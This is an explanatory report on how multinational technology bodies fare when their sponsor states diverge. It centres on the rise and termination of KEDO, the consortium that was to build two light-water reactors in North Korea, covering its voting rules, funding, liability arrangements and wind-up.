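# How joint multinational bodies for sensitive technology fare when their sponsor states lose a shared purpose

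## What joint technology bodies are, and how sponsors lose a shared purpose

A joint technology body (or "joint body") is an organisation or company that several states set up by agreement to finance, supply, operate or test a technology. Most existing ones work in nuclear energy, space flight and large-scale research. Urenco, for instance, enriches uranium under British, Dutch and German ownership. The leading example of a joint body that lost its sponsors is the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which the United States, Japan and South Korea founded in 1995 to supply two nuclear reactors to North Korea.

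A sponsor state is a state whose money, approval or hardware the joint body needs in order to work. The shared purpose is the outcome that all the sponsors want from the body, though each nearly always wants other things from it too.

There are now similar proposals for artificial intelligence. Some would pool compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Others concern evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Either kind of body may have to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

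### Why states share

Uranium enrichment shows why a state might want a technology and also want partners in running it. An enrichment plant raises the concentration of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 3.5% for a typical power reactor. Weapons usually use about 93%, but getting there from reactor fuel takes less work than the percentages suggest. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's study for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, reports that going from 0.7% to 2% takes as much work as going from 2% to 93%. A technology like this, with both civil and military uses, is called dual-use.

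The group reviewed the case for making such plants multinational, but did not claim that all its members favoured doing so. The most obvious reason is cost. Most fuel-cycle plants become cheaper per unit of output as they grow, and a shared plant will probably be larger than a national one. Sponsors can also split the bill unevenly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, put the expected price of KEDO's reactors at more than $4 billion, most of it to come from South Korea and Japan. But savings alone will not hold partners together, and a government determined to acquire weapons may refuse even a lucrative offer.

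States also run plants jointly to watch one another. With staff from several countries on site, anyone who wants to divert material needs accomplices of other nationalities. Foreign staff may also hinder what the IAEA group calls breakout, in which the state hosting the plant expels them and runs it for itself.

Some joint bodies supply an outside country and ask it to promise in return not to build its own plant. The appeal of this offer depends on why the country wanted a plant. Reliable deliveries help if it feared dependence or had a bad experience with past suppliers. They help much less if it wanted prestige or industrial spin-offs, and the group thought that such a government would need further inducements, not necessarily nuclear ones.

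Governments may also find a joint project easier to defend to their own public, and the host country gains investment and jobs. But a country that agrees to bury its partners' nuclear waste may face more opposition at home than if it buried only its own.

Two sponsors can sign the same agreement for different reasons on this list, and the group advised structuring the deal so that every party considers itself a net winner. History suggests that this is hard. Between 1975 and 1987, a series of international studies mostly found joint fuel-cycle arrangements technically feasible and, on the energy forecasts of the day, economically attractive. The efforts still failed, in the group's judgement mainly because governments could not agree on which non-proliferation commitments would entitle a state to take part.

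### The parts, and what passes between them

The founding agreement that creates the body has to settle who may join, how the partners make decisions, who pays, where disputes go, and what happens after a withdrawal or an insolvency. An executive board of the sponsors' representatives controls the budget and makes the main decisions, which the permanent staff, called the secretariat, carry out. Contractors do most of the building. The host state provides the site and often has other duties. In KEDO's case, North Korea was to operate, maintain and regulate the finished reactors.

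These bodies vary widely in design. Urenco has commercial managers alongside a committee of governments. Foreign partners in Eurodif, a French enrichment company, put in money and received enriched uranium but had no access to the technology.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1995; World and Japan Database copy), KEDO's charter, sets out how the organization was funded. Each year the executive director, who headed the secretariat, drew up a budget and the board approved it. Members then gave whatever funds they considered appropriate, either to KEDO or directly to its contractors, and only as their own laws and budget votes allowed. They could also make in-kind contributions of equipment or services. The executive director valued these, and the board ruled on any dispute about the value.

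To obtain hardware and know-how, the project needed approval from its board and from the exporting state, and the secretariat controlled neither decision. The board had to approve any contract above a set size, and American firms needed authorisation from the US Department of Energy before they could transfer reactor technology to the project. GAO found that each authorisation lasted five years, and that the department would suspend it if either the United States or North Korea abandoned the underlying deal.

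KEDO's staff formally answered to no government, and the members promised not to pressure them. But the executive director worked under the board's control, serving a two-year term that the board could end early. A secretariat in that position can administer an agreement competently but cannot make up for its sponsors' loss of political will.

Nearly every such agreement uses the terms legal personality and immunity. Legal personality is a body's capacity to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits in its own name. Immunity is protection from the jurisdiction of a country's courts. The anti-nuclear group WISE (1996) reported that KEDO negotiated a separate protocol with North Korea on its own legal status and immunities.

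An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if someone brings claims against it. Channelling of liability is a legal rule that makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for accident damage. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, American law achieves much the same result by letting victims sue other parties but requiring the operator to indemnify those parties.

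A cross-waiver is a promise by partners not to sue one another for damage arising in their joint work. The space station partners have one, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in its *Cross-Waiver of Liability*. Each partner must extend the waiver to its own contractors and users, but the waiver does not cover wilful misconduct or an injured person's own claim.

KEDO's charter also freed its members from liability for the organisation's obligations, so anyone with a claim under its contracts would have to bring it against KEDO itself. This is one reason a joint body may have to outlive its project. After the work stops, lawyers and accountants still have to handle the wind-up, which means settling contracts, debts, property and claims.

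### Four ways to lose a shared purpose

Sponsors most commonly lose a shared purpose through a change of government. A new administration inherits its predecessor's agreement without its predecessor's reasons, and the agreement's legal form determines how tightly it binds. The 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea, which led to KEDO, was a non-binding political agreement. State Department officials told GAO that they wanted the flexibility to respond to North Korea's behaviour, and later administrations have that flexibility too. GAO also warned that such deals need no prior approval from Congress but can then put pressure on it to fund them, which seems a poor way to win a legislature's lasting support. KEDO's charter did bind its members, but only to contribute whatever amount each thought fit.

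Sponsors that supply a technology in exchange for restraint may lose their shared purpose if the recipient breaks the bargain. KEDO's work was conditional on North Korea's compliance, and KEDO could take "appropriate steps" if North Korea failed to comply. Those steps were undefined, so the sponsors would have to decide on them after a breach, when one might want to punish North Korea and another to keep talking.

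The damaging act can fall outside the agreement. On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage missile across northern Japan. The sponsors had planned to sign a $4.6 billion cost-sharing resolution for KEDO that day, according to a lecture that ICAS, a Korean-American policy institute, published in 1999. The main North Korean pledges that GAO describes concern reactors, spent fuel and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not missiles.

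Sometimes sponsors lose a shared purpose without any misconduct, because the technology becomes available elsewhere, for example on the open market. In 2005 the IAEA group found that world enrichment capacity exceeded demand. It cited a power plant in Finland that had, within two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A country that can choose among that many suppliers has less reason to accept a joint body's conditions.

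Sponsors can also lose a shared purpose when the technology leaks. Designs for early centrifuges (the spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes) had spread through smuggling networks and the internet, while technical progress had made small national plants more affordable. But the group judged that advanced designs remained out of reach, and that a newcomer could not reproduce some twenty years of development experience in a few years. Model weights are less protected in this way because a thief who copies them gets the finished product, though he still needs compute to run it.

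Finally, the sponsors may become adversaries, perhaps over something unrelated to the technology. The group thought partners needed to trust each other both to create a joint nuclear facility and to operate it. Without trust, the arrangements that made the body attractive become liabilities. A plant hosted by a partner is now on a rival's soil, foreign staff who were there to reassure everyone begin to seem like a security risk, and a supplier can cut off deliveries to gain leverage in another quarrel. The group saw the same difficulty in a "virtual" fuel bank, in which supplier countries would promise to release enriched uranium in an emergency, because much of the uranium would sit in the countries that the worried customers trusted least.

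These causes can feed one another. A broken bargain, for example, may give a new government the reason it wanted to stop paying.

### How consent lapses

A joint body that depends on repeated political consent can stop working when one sponsor's consent lapses, often long before any sponsor formally leaves. A sponsor can exit by following the procedure in the founding agreement or by no longer paying, approving or delivering.

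A KEDO sponsor that had lost interest could stop the work by doing nothing. The board decided by consensus of the three original members, so each had a veto. In a further agreement (World and Japan Database, 1997), the same three governments undertook not to submit a draft decision to the board unless they had already reached consensus among themselves. The budget needed approval every year, and contributions were voluntary. Formal withdrawal required ninety days' written notice.

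A single sponsor could block decisions that KEDO's work needed but could not abolish the organisation, because terminating or suspending its charter required the written agreement of all the original members. The board could, however, suspend the reactor project itself. In November 2004 it extended an existing suspension by another year, and the last workers left the site in January 2006, by KEDO's own account. The suspension had left KEDO's agreements with North Korea in force.

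How a joint body fares depends largely on what happens when its sponsors make no decision. If legislatures must approve its funding each year, the work stops when they fail to act. A company that sells its product to paying customers under long contracts can carry on, at least until it needs a new licence or a new plant. The failure described here should therefore harm some joint bodies much more than others. The general claim could also be wrong, and it would look weak if joint bodies usually kept working through their sponsors' quarrels until somebody gave formal notice, or if lapsed consent usually returned before operations suffered.

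### Three measures of durability

Whether a joint body "lasted" depends on whether one counts its legal existence, its operations (enriching, building, flying, testing) or its original purpose. The original purpose survives as long as the sponsors still get, or can still realistically expect, the outcome for which they founded the body.

Scholars of international organisations have come to distrust survival as a measure on its own. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, but a count of deaths leaves out the bodies that still exist and do very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) puts those bodies in a separate category. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own historical baseline and sorts the results into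 life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Gray cautions that a stagnant organisation may preserve legal authority and institutional memory, and can adapt when the politics improve. A quiet year therefore does not prove that a joint body has failed, and a busy one does not prove success, because a count of meetings cannot show whether the sponsors are still getting what they wanted.

An invented case shows how the measures can give different results for the same body. Suppose that states A, B and C set up a company in 2000 to enrich uranium at a plant in A. They promise country D cheap reactor fuel, and D promises not to build an enrichment plant. In 2008 D builds one anyway. The company finds other customers and keeps its plant running at full capacity, so its operations survive even though its original purpose is lost.

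In 2015 the plant needs an expensive overhaul. B's parliament declines to pay, B's representative withholds approval of the budget, and the plant shuts, although B has not withdrawn from anything. The company keeps a small office until 2024 while its lawyers settle with the contractors, so a register of international bodies would list it as active for nine years after it last enriched uranium.

If D instead keeps its promise and every other detail stays the same, the sponsors' purpose outlasts the company's operations. By 2015 D can buy all the fuel it needs on the open market, and it still does so after the shutdown rather than building a plant. The company no longer makes anything, but the sponsors have what they wanted from it.

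## KEDO: how the North Korean reactor consortium lost its sponsors

### The 1994 bargain

KEDO existed to carry out the Agreed Framework, the deal that ended a nuclear crisis. In 1993 North Korea clashed with the IAEA over how much plutonium it had produced and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the middle of 1994 the United States and North Korea were close to war. They signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

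North Korea promised to freeze, and eventually dismantle, its graphite-moderated reactors. It had one running at Yongbyon, with an output of 5 megawatts of electricity (MWe), and two under construction, of 50 and 200 MWe. The freeze also covered a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, and some 8,000 spent fuel rods were to stay in storage under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 MWe each, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, explains that Washington offered light-water reactors to a country it suspected of building bombs because their waste is harder to divert to weapons, inspectors can monitor them more easily, and North Korea could not make the fuel rods itself.

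The sponsors would receive the most valuable concessions last, and until then they were paying for a freeze that North Korea could reverse in weeks. *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (Wit, 1999), a viewpoint by the State Department's coordinator for the Framework, describes the sequence. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production only when much of the reactor work was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived. The spent fuel would start leaving the country after those components arrived, and the final dismantling would begin when the first reactor was complete.

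The sponsors also wanted different things from the deal. Washington wanted to stop the plutonium programme but not to pay for the reactors. Quinones (2006), an American diplomat who worked on the deal, recalls in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) A Bridge Too Far?* that the negotiators looked to South Korea and Japan for money early on, since neither reactors nor funds seemed likely to come from Washington. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, expected the North to collapse and disliked an agreement that might prop it up. He still offered to fund most of the project because, in Quinones's telling, he hoped to take control of it and force the North to deal with him. Japan endorsed the idea but hesitated to pay.

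North Korea wanted a commitment from the United States and resisted taking South Korean reactors. President Clinton sent Kim Jong Il a letter promising that the United States would provide the reactors and the oil if other arrangements failed.

### Who could stop what

Under KEDO's 1995 charter (The World and Japan Database), any founder could stop the work by withholding its vote (Article VI) or its money (Articles X and XIII(d)). Founders could also leave on ninety days' notice (Article XV), but they hardly needed that right to stop the work.

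The voting rules changed on 19 September 1997, when the European Union joined the board through Euratom, its atomic energy community. An amendment signed that day, "The World and Japan" Database's *Protocol Amending the Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy* (1997), formally ended the founders' vetoes by letting the board decide by majority vote when it could not reach consensus. A majority could also amend, suspend or terminate the charter.

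The founders withdrew these concessions the same day by agreeing to act only by consensus among themselves ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement on Cooperation among the Original Members of the Korean Peninsula Energy*, 1997). The consensus rule also covered changes to the charter, and the founders promised not to enlarge the board beyond five seats unless new voting rules protected their consensus. The European representative's vote therefore could not decide anything, because the founders held three of the four votes and a proposal they disagreed on never reached a vote.

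Aoki reports that South Korea, as the largest contributor, wanted a small group to make the decisions. Donor countries outside KEDO's board had no say over spending, and Wit thought this made them unlikely to give more.

It also shaped KEDO's end, because Washington could not terminate the project without Seoul, and Seoul could not continue it without Washington.

### The money

The founders put the cost of the reactors at about $4.6 billion. South Korea offered to pay 70%, and Japan agreed to pay 116.5 billion yen, then about $1 billion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Japan was to provide 30% for two years and 22% after that, which left 8% for other countries. Those countries covered that share, at least for a time.

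The United States planned only a symbolic contribution to the reactors but took the lead on the oil. In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect an annual cost of $20 million to $30 million. By early 1999 Wit thought that Washington needed to pay $50 million to $60 million a year to clear KEDO's debts and keep the oil flowing. The European Union's seat on the board came with a contribution, which Aoki puts at $15 million a year for five years. KEDO puts it at €15 million a year, raised to €20 million in December 2001.

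The oil deliveries were underfunded from the start. The Defense Department had to find $5 million for the first one because nobody had budgeted for it. KEDO then borrowed from its suppliers, and by early 1998 it owed them nearly $50 million and shipments had begun to stop. The delays may have had little physical effect on North Korea. Quinones writes that its old power plants could not burn all the oil they received, and that the surplus was put in pits once the tanks were full. But Pyongyang treated the deliveries as a test of American sincerity, and North Korean opponents of the deal cited every delay.

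A Wikipedia contributor, Rwendland (2007), in *KEDO funding*, tabulated the contributions listed in KEDO's 2005 annual report. The main categories, in millions of dollars, were:

| Year | Reactors | Fuel oil | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 1996 | 6.0 | 24.6 | 0 |
| 1997 | 0 | 22.9 | 0 |
| 1998 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 0 | 63.3 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 412.5 | 63.2 | 18.6 |
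| 2001 | 322.8 | 72.2 | 37.7 |
| 2002 | 316.6 | 88.0 | 45.5 |
| 2003 | 354.8 | 0 | 58.3 |
| 2004 | 98.7 | 0 | 66.1 |
| 2005 | 29.3 | 0 | 72.8 |

The annual report lists total spending of $2.51 billion, including $1.55 billion for the reactors, which never produced any electricity. (The yearly reactor figures add up to about $35 million more, a discrepancy the chart's compiler left in place.) NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, a profile by an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, attributes $1.13 billion of the reactor spending to South Korea. That is about 72%, roughly the share Seoul had promised.

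### Five years to a building contract

Less than three weeks after the signing in Geneva, the Republicans won control of Congress. Many of them regarded the Framework as appeasement. That November, Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, tried to reassure Congress by promising that South Korea and Japan would pay, and Congress held the administration to this. When Quinones went to ask for money in March 1995, a senior committee aide told him Congress had already heard that the deal would need no American funds. The promise also annoyed politicians in Seoul and Tokyo, who thought Washington was taking their money for granted.

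Negotiations with North Korea were slow too. The two sides did not settle the reactor supply contract until December 1995, partly because the North did not want to call the reactors South Korean. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground on the South's coast after landing commandos, and KEDO's dealings with the North stopped until Pyongyang expressed regret. Work began at Kumho, on the north-east coast, in August 1997, shortly before a financial crisis hit South Korea.

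The sponsors' positions began to shift in 1998. Kim Dae-jung, who became South Korea's president that February, wanted reconciliation with the North. The reactors suited his policy, and he confirmed South Korea's 70% share of their cost. Japan suspended its part in the project after North Korea fired a missile over Japanese territory in August, but returned after a few months under pressure from Washington and Seoul. The US Congress approved the next year's oil money on condition that the administration made progress on North Korea's missiles and on access to a suspected underground nuclear site. American inspectors visited the site in May 1999 and found the suspicions groundless.

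On 15 December 1999 KEDO signed a turnkey contract that made the state-owned Korea Electric Power Corporation responsible for delivering a complete plant. KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract* gives the base value as $4.182 billion, subject to escalation. The target for finishing the first reactor was still 2003, which assumed that construction would start in 1995 or 1996.

### From slowdown to termination

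George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and told Kim Dae-jung in March that he was sceptical of talks with the North. *The Unfinished Project* (Chang 2006), by the South Korean diplomat who chaired KEDO's board, dates the first "ominous signs" to this period and to the inconclusive talks over inspections. Yet the work sped up. Full-scale construction began in September 2001, and the builders poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002.

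In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to running a secret uranium enrichment programme, which could provide a second route to a bomb. On 14 November KEDO's whole board, including South Korea, condemned the programme and suspended oil shipments from December. Its statement made later shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the programme (KEDO 2002). North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, and restarted the Yongbyon reactor.

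By now Washington wanted to end the reactor project as well. Japan had hoped to normalise relations with North Korea, and Prime Minister Koizumi had visited Pyongyang that September. But the dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens turned the Japanese public against the North, and the government needed public support to keep paying. South Korea still wanted the reactors. It had accepted the end of the oil shipments, but these were chiefly Washington's responsibility, and Seoul probably could not have continued them.

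The board first compromised on what Chang calls an "invisible slowdown". KEDO cut the work to a minimum, hoping to pressure North Korea without announcing a halt. The slowdown does not show in the accounts, since contributions for the reactors were higher in 2003 than in 2002. Some of that money may have paid for components that factories had already started to make.

In November 2003, KEDO's board suspended construction for a year. According to PBS (2003), the Bush administration would have preferred to end the project permanently, while South Korea, which had invested $1 billion, was reluctant to scrap it. The suspension gave Washington a halt to construction without requiring Seoul to abandon the unfinished plant, which KEDO would maintain in case work resumed. In November 2004, the board extended the suspension for another year.

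In July 2005, South Korea offered to replace the Kumho reactors with electricity sent across the border if North Korea dismantled its nuclear programme. It would supply two million kilowatts, as much as the two reactors would have produced. Chang describes the decision as "almost painful" and credits it with bringing North Korea back to the six-party talks, which also included China and Russia.

In a joint statement that September, the parties to the talks agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". At the same meeting the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, announced that the United States supported ending KEDO by the end of the year. A former KEDO official recalls in 38 North's *KEDO* that the staff in New York had no warning, although workers were still at the site and the evacuation plans were still under review.

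The board agreed in principle to terminate the project in November 2005. North Korea then ended the agreements that covered KEDO's presence at Kumho, and the last workers left by ship on 8 January 2006. Chang put the project at 35% complete. The board formally terminated it on 31 May 2006, and South Korea was to pay the cost of settling with the contractors.

### Why Seoul could not save it

South Korea had a veto and the largest financial stake, and its governments under Kim Dae-jung and his successor Roh Moo-hyun believed in the project. It twice used the veto to get the project suspended instead of cancelled. But a veto could not restart the work, and each suspension expired after a year, so Seoul had to keep going back to partners who wanted to stop.

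Paying the whole bill would not have solved this, because the reactors were based on an American design and important components needed a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and North Korea, which Washington was unlikely to conclude. In 2004 the European Union's representative on the board, Jean-Pierre Leng, proposed that KEDO finish the plant and run it for thirty to fifty years under IAEA supervision, instead of handing it to North Korea. This might have eased American fears about plutonium, but Chang thought nobody could seriously consider it unless North Korea changed its attitude to nuclear weapons.

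Waiting was also expensive. In 2005, when no construction was under way, interest made up about two-thirds of all contributions to KEDO. South Koreans complained that they were paying for most of the project while the United States took the credit. Seoul mainly wanted peace and reconciliation with the North, which it could try to achieve by supplying electricity instead of reactors.

The United States, Japan and South Korea were allies, and their quarrels with one another were less serious than the one each had with North Korea, which was the recipient and had no seat on the board. Aoki judges that conflicts inside KEDO never threatened the project. That seems right for ordinary disputes, such as Japan's objection to the name "East Sea" for the Sea of Japan, which delayed an environmental report. The judgment is harder to accept for 2003 to 2005, when the members disagreed over whether the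 project should exist. The alliance may have kept that disagreement polite, and it may also have made Seoul more willing to give way. Rival sponsors might behave quite differently.

### Four explanations for the end

The board blamed North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that its supply agreement with KEDO required. This charge has considerable merit. More than three years before the dispute, Wit wrote that the Framework banned enrichment because it incorporated a 1991 agreement between the two Koreas. North Korea also committed open breaches by expelling the inspectors and restarting the reactor.

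But those open breaches came after the oil cut-off, and North Korea maintained that the United States had broken the deal first. Suspected breaches also did not always draw the same response. In 1998 the Clinton administration negotiated a visit to the suspected underground site. In 2002 the board stopped the oil the month after the enrichment dispute began. The two cases differ somewhat, since the Americans said that North Korea had admitted the programme in 2002. Even so, a government that wanted to save the Framework would probably have tried harder to negotiate first.

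Some of KEDO's former staff blame the Bush administration. *Agreed Framework was murdered by the Bush administration* (Shorrock, 2018) quotes Robert Carlin, who worked for KEDO, as saying the Framework "did not fail; it was murdered". The former official in 38 North writes that the administration pushed KEDO "off a cliff", with Tokyo close behind and Seoul following reluctantly. Former staff are not neutral about who ended the project, but the public record supports their account of Washington's intentions. In January 2004 the State Department said it saw "no future" for the reactors, and Kerr, in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*, reports that Washington repeatedly pressed the board to end the project while Seoul resisted.

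This account is weakest for the period before October 2002. By then the administration had disliked the project for twenty-one months, yet the project was still growing, and contributions for oil peaked in 2002. Washington's hostility seems not to have been enough to stop the project until the administration could cite the enrichment dispute, a reason the other sponsors could accept, or at least not easily reject.

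Chronic underfunding explains much of KEDO's trouble before 1999, including the late oil deliveries, but it is a poor explanation for the project's end. KEDO stopped building the reactors just after the three best-funded years in its history.

Delay is a more plausible cause. Had the first reactor been nearly ready in 2002, cancelling it would have wasted far more money, and North Korea would have had more to lose by restarting Yongbyon. The former official in 38 North argues that a reactor close to completion would have provided real leverage. However, an earlier start might only have brought the crisis forward, because the project would also have reached the IAEA's examination of North Korea's nuclear past sooner. Wit expected the examination to take up to two years even with full cooperation, and the North was already refusing to help preserve the evidence. North Korea also lacked an electricity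 grid that could handle the reactors, and nobody had settled who would pay for an accident.

On balance, the enrichment dispute best explains when KEDO began to fail, and the American reversal best explains why its sponsors never repaired it. The delay made it easier for them to abandon the project.

### What the sponsors got for their money

Chang's case for KEDO rests mainly on the plutonium freeze. IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen sites from November 1994 until the end of 2002. Without the freeze, he argues, North Korea could have made enough plutonium in a decade for several tens of bombs. He concedes that North Korea may have continued in secret, but thinks any hidden programme would have had to be small.

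Sceptics reply that North Korea was stalling, and that it took the oil and aid while secretly working on weapons and missiles. Wit reports this theory without endorsing it. The ending gives the sceptics some support, because the North undid the freeze within weeks, later claimed to have extracted plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Still, the known reactors made no plutonium for eight years, a long postponement that cost the sponsors much less than the full price of the reactors. It is less clear how much credit KEDO deserves, since the freeze began before KEDO existed and depended on the whole Framework, which included more than the reactors and oil.

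The other claim is that KEDO brought the two Koreas into contact. Choi Young-jin, its first South Korean deputy director, called the organisation "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue", because officials who could not meet openly could meet as members of an international delegation. Before the groundbreaking in 1997, experts from the two sides often negotiated without any foreigners present. About a thousand South Korean workers came into contact with North Koreans through the project. Chang believes that their equipment and way of working must have been a "formidable psychological shock" to the North, but he offers no evidence of this. The dialogue was real, but KEDO could no longer provide it once the last workers had left Kumho.

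## How KEDO's secretariat handled liability, disputes and the wind-up

### The staff in New York and Kumho

An American executive director ran KEDO's headquarters in New York with two deputies, one from South Korea and one from Japan. The charter, which the World and Japan Database reproduces, reserved these three posts for nationals of the founding states. It also required the director to seek a fair balance of the three nationalities among the other staff. In 1996 GAO counted four Americans, three Japanese and three South Koreans in the ten most senior jobs.

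Under the charter the staff answered to no government, although some were on loan from one. Aoki writes that Tokyo and Seoul sent officials from various ministries for fixed periods, while many of the Americans were contractors who stayed for the length of the project. Giving this group a common sense of mission took considerable effort. KEDO held joint lunches and social gatherings until the staff no longer needed them. Officials who expect to return to their ministries will probably keep those ministries' interests in mind, whatever the charter requires. They will also know whom to call there, which may have been worth more to KEDO than strict independence.

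The secretariat's staff mainly raised money, supervised contracts and negotiated with North Korea, and relied on contractors for engineering. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) was to build the reactors, and an American firm, Duke Engineering & Services, provided technical support. KEDO did not have the expertise to test a finished plant.

KEDO also kept a small office at Kumho, with American, Japanese and South Korean staff. None of their governments had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so the office did some of the work of an embassy, giving KEDO's workers consular protection and dealing with the North Korean authorities. It also reported to New York on events at the site and provided some technical oversight of construction.

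### Who was to pay for an accident

A serious reactor accident could cost far more than KEDO would ever have. Its members wanted to supply the reactors without becoming liable for an accident, so they wrote several protections into the charter and into the supply agreement that KEDO signed with North Korea in December 1995. GAO examined these protections in 1996 and judged that they would probably be adequate once KEDO had negotiated the missing parts.

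For damage inside North Korea, the main protection was channelling, under which North Korea had to make the plant's operator, a North Korean entity, liable for a nuclear accident regardless of fault and ensure that the operator could pay. North Korea also gave up any right to claim against KEDO or its contractors for nuclear damage. For any other claim under the agreement, it could recover only from KEDO's own property and assets. Article XIII(b) of the charter freed the members from liability for anything KEDO did or owed.

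Channelling needed a North Korean law that did not yet exist, and KEDO intended to help draft it. Until it passed, nothing in the agreements clearly prevented North Korean citizens, or organisations outside the government, from suing KEDO or its members.

Claims from abroad were a bigger worry. An accident seemed most likely to harm China and Russia, and an agreement between KEDO and North Korea could not bind a Chinese farmer or a Russian fishing company. The two main treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris and Vienna Conventions, generally require victims to sue in the country where the accident happened. But neither North Korea nor any of KEDO's founders belonged to either treaty, so foreign victims could try suing in their own courts.

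North Korea had to indemnify KEDO and its contractors against foreign claims and to back the indemnity with insurance or other financial security. The supply agreement did not specify an amount. It was unclear whether North Korea would have to cover an entire court award or only a fixed part of it, and what would happen if the award exceeded the insurance.

The indemnity also did not name KEDO's members. The State Department argued that naming them would be inconsistent with KEDO's status as an independent body. This argument has some logic, because a court might wonder why the United States needed an indemnity for the acts of a supposedly separate organisation. But the omission made the members' protection abroad depend heavily on whether foreign judges accepted that KEDO was separate from them.

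GAO thought courts should accept KEDO's independent status because it had its own board and staff, could make contracts and bring lawsuits, and had employees who answered to no government. But a sceptical judge could note that KEDO had a narrow and temporary purpose, which the United States had largely initiated, and that Americans held almost half of the senior posts. The charter did not expressly give KEDO international legal personality. The only countries known to have recognised its independent status were North Korea and KEDO's nine members at the time, and other countries generally have no duty to recognise an organisation with so few members. American leadership of the staff may have helped to reassure Washington, but it also gave foreign claimants an argument for treating KEDO as an American agency.

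Testing posed a separate problem, because KEDO had to test each reactor before handing it over, and whoever operated the plant during the tests might be liable under the channelling law. To avoid ever being the operator, KEDO planned to have North Korea or a contractor run the reactor, though GAO doubted that anyone would do so without payment. KEDO argued that a release during testing would be small and would probably stay within North Korea. It later said that the North's General Bureau of Atomic Energy would become responsible for operating each unit once initial system tests were over and the fuel was in place. That seems to leave fuel loading as the step that most needed another operator.

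KEDO's last safeguard was its control of the fuel. It promised not to ship any, or let the reactors start up, until it and its members were satisfied with all the protections. A reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, so KEDO could begin construction before it had settled who would be liable. Withholding fuel would also give KEDO leverage, since North Korea would be waiting to use two nearly finished reactors. But by then the sponsors would have spent more than $4 billion, and they might have been tempted to accept a weak agreement rather than leave the plant idle.

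### A hypothetical accident

A hypothetical accident shows how these protections would have worked together. Suppose KEDO finishes the first reactor, and North Korea passes the channelling law, signs a full indemnity and buys $300 million of insurance against foreign claims. Two years after North Korea takes over the plant, a pump fails and the reactor releases radioactive material. The accident causes $200 million of damage in North Korea and $2 billion of damage to fishing companies in the Russian Far East.

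The North Korean victims can claim compensation only from the operator, a state body, so in practice their own government decides whether they receive anything. The government cannot make KEDO reimburse it, even if the pump was faulty when KEDO delivered it.

The fishing companies sue the operator, KEDO and the United States in a Russian court. The court may choose to apply North Korean law, in which case only the operator is liable. The insurer pays $300 million and North Korea owes the remaining $1.7 billion.

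If the court holds KEDO liable instead, KEDO claims on the insurance and then on the indemnity. North Korea still has to pay the $1.7 billion. If it refuses, the companies can pursue KEDO's own assets, but by then the largest of these would probably be North Korea's debt for the reactors, which it had agreed to repay without interest over many years, so the companies would again be trying to collect from North Korea.

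A judgment against the United States would be harder to obtain. The court would have to treat KEDO as part of its member governments or disregard the charter's exemption for members. The United States would plead sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue a state without its consent. It accepts that this immunity does not generally cover a government's commercial activities, and a Russian judge might well regard supplying a power station as commercial. But it could still contest the enforcement of any award.

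If the pump had failed during testing, while KEPCO was running the plant for KEDO, the channelling law might instead have made KEPCO liable. KEPCO would then have had to rely on North Korea's indemnity.

North Korea is formally liable for nearly all damage from an accident, but the victims would probably bear most of the loss unless another government volunteered to help. GAO warned that if an accident happened before the liability protections were complete, the United States, and perhaps Japan and South Korea to a lesser extent, could face strong political and humanitarian pressure to pay. That pressure would hardly be weaker if the protections were complete but North Korea had no money.

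### General Electric and the missing protocol

The lack of a liability agreement caused trouble long before any fuel was due. General Electric had supplied turbine generators for Ulchin 3 and 4, the South Korean reactors on which KEDO modelled its own. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company refused to supply them for North Korea unless the US government gave specific liability guarantees. KEDO's spokesman, Marc Vogelaar, said the company was generally "not keen" on equipping the North Korean plant. After General Electric withdrew, South Korean officials warned that construction might be delayed, according to the same magazine. KEDO later announced a contract for the turbine generators with Doosan, a South Korean manufacturer, and a consortium of Hitachi and Toshiba.

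KEDO's control of the fuel did little to protect a company in General Electric's position. KEDO and its members could refuse to ship fuel if they were unhappy with the protections, but a supplier that had already delivered its turbines would have no say. It needed to know the terms when it signed its contract, and all it had was North Korea's promise to arrange an indemnity later. The guarantee that General Electric wanted would also have defeated much of the purpose of the design, which was to keep the American government from having to pay. KEDO lost a preferred contractor and probably some time because its liability arrangements were unfinished, but it found other suppliers and construction continued.

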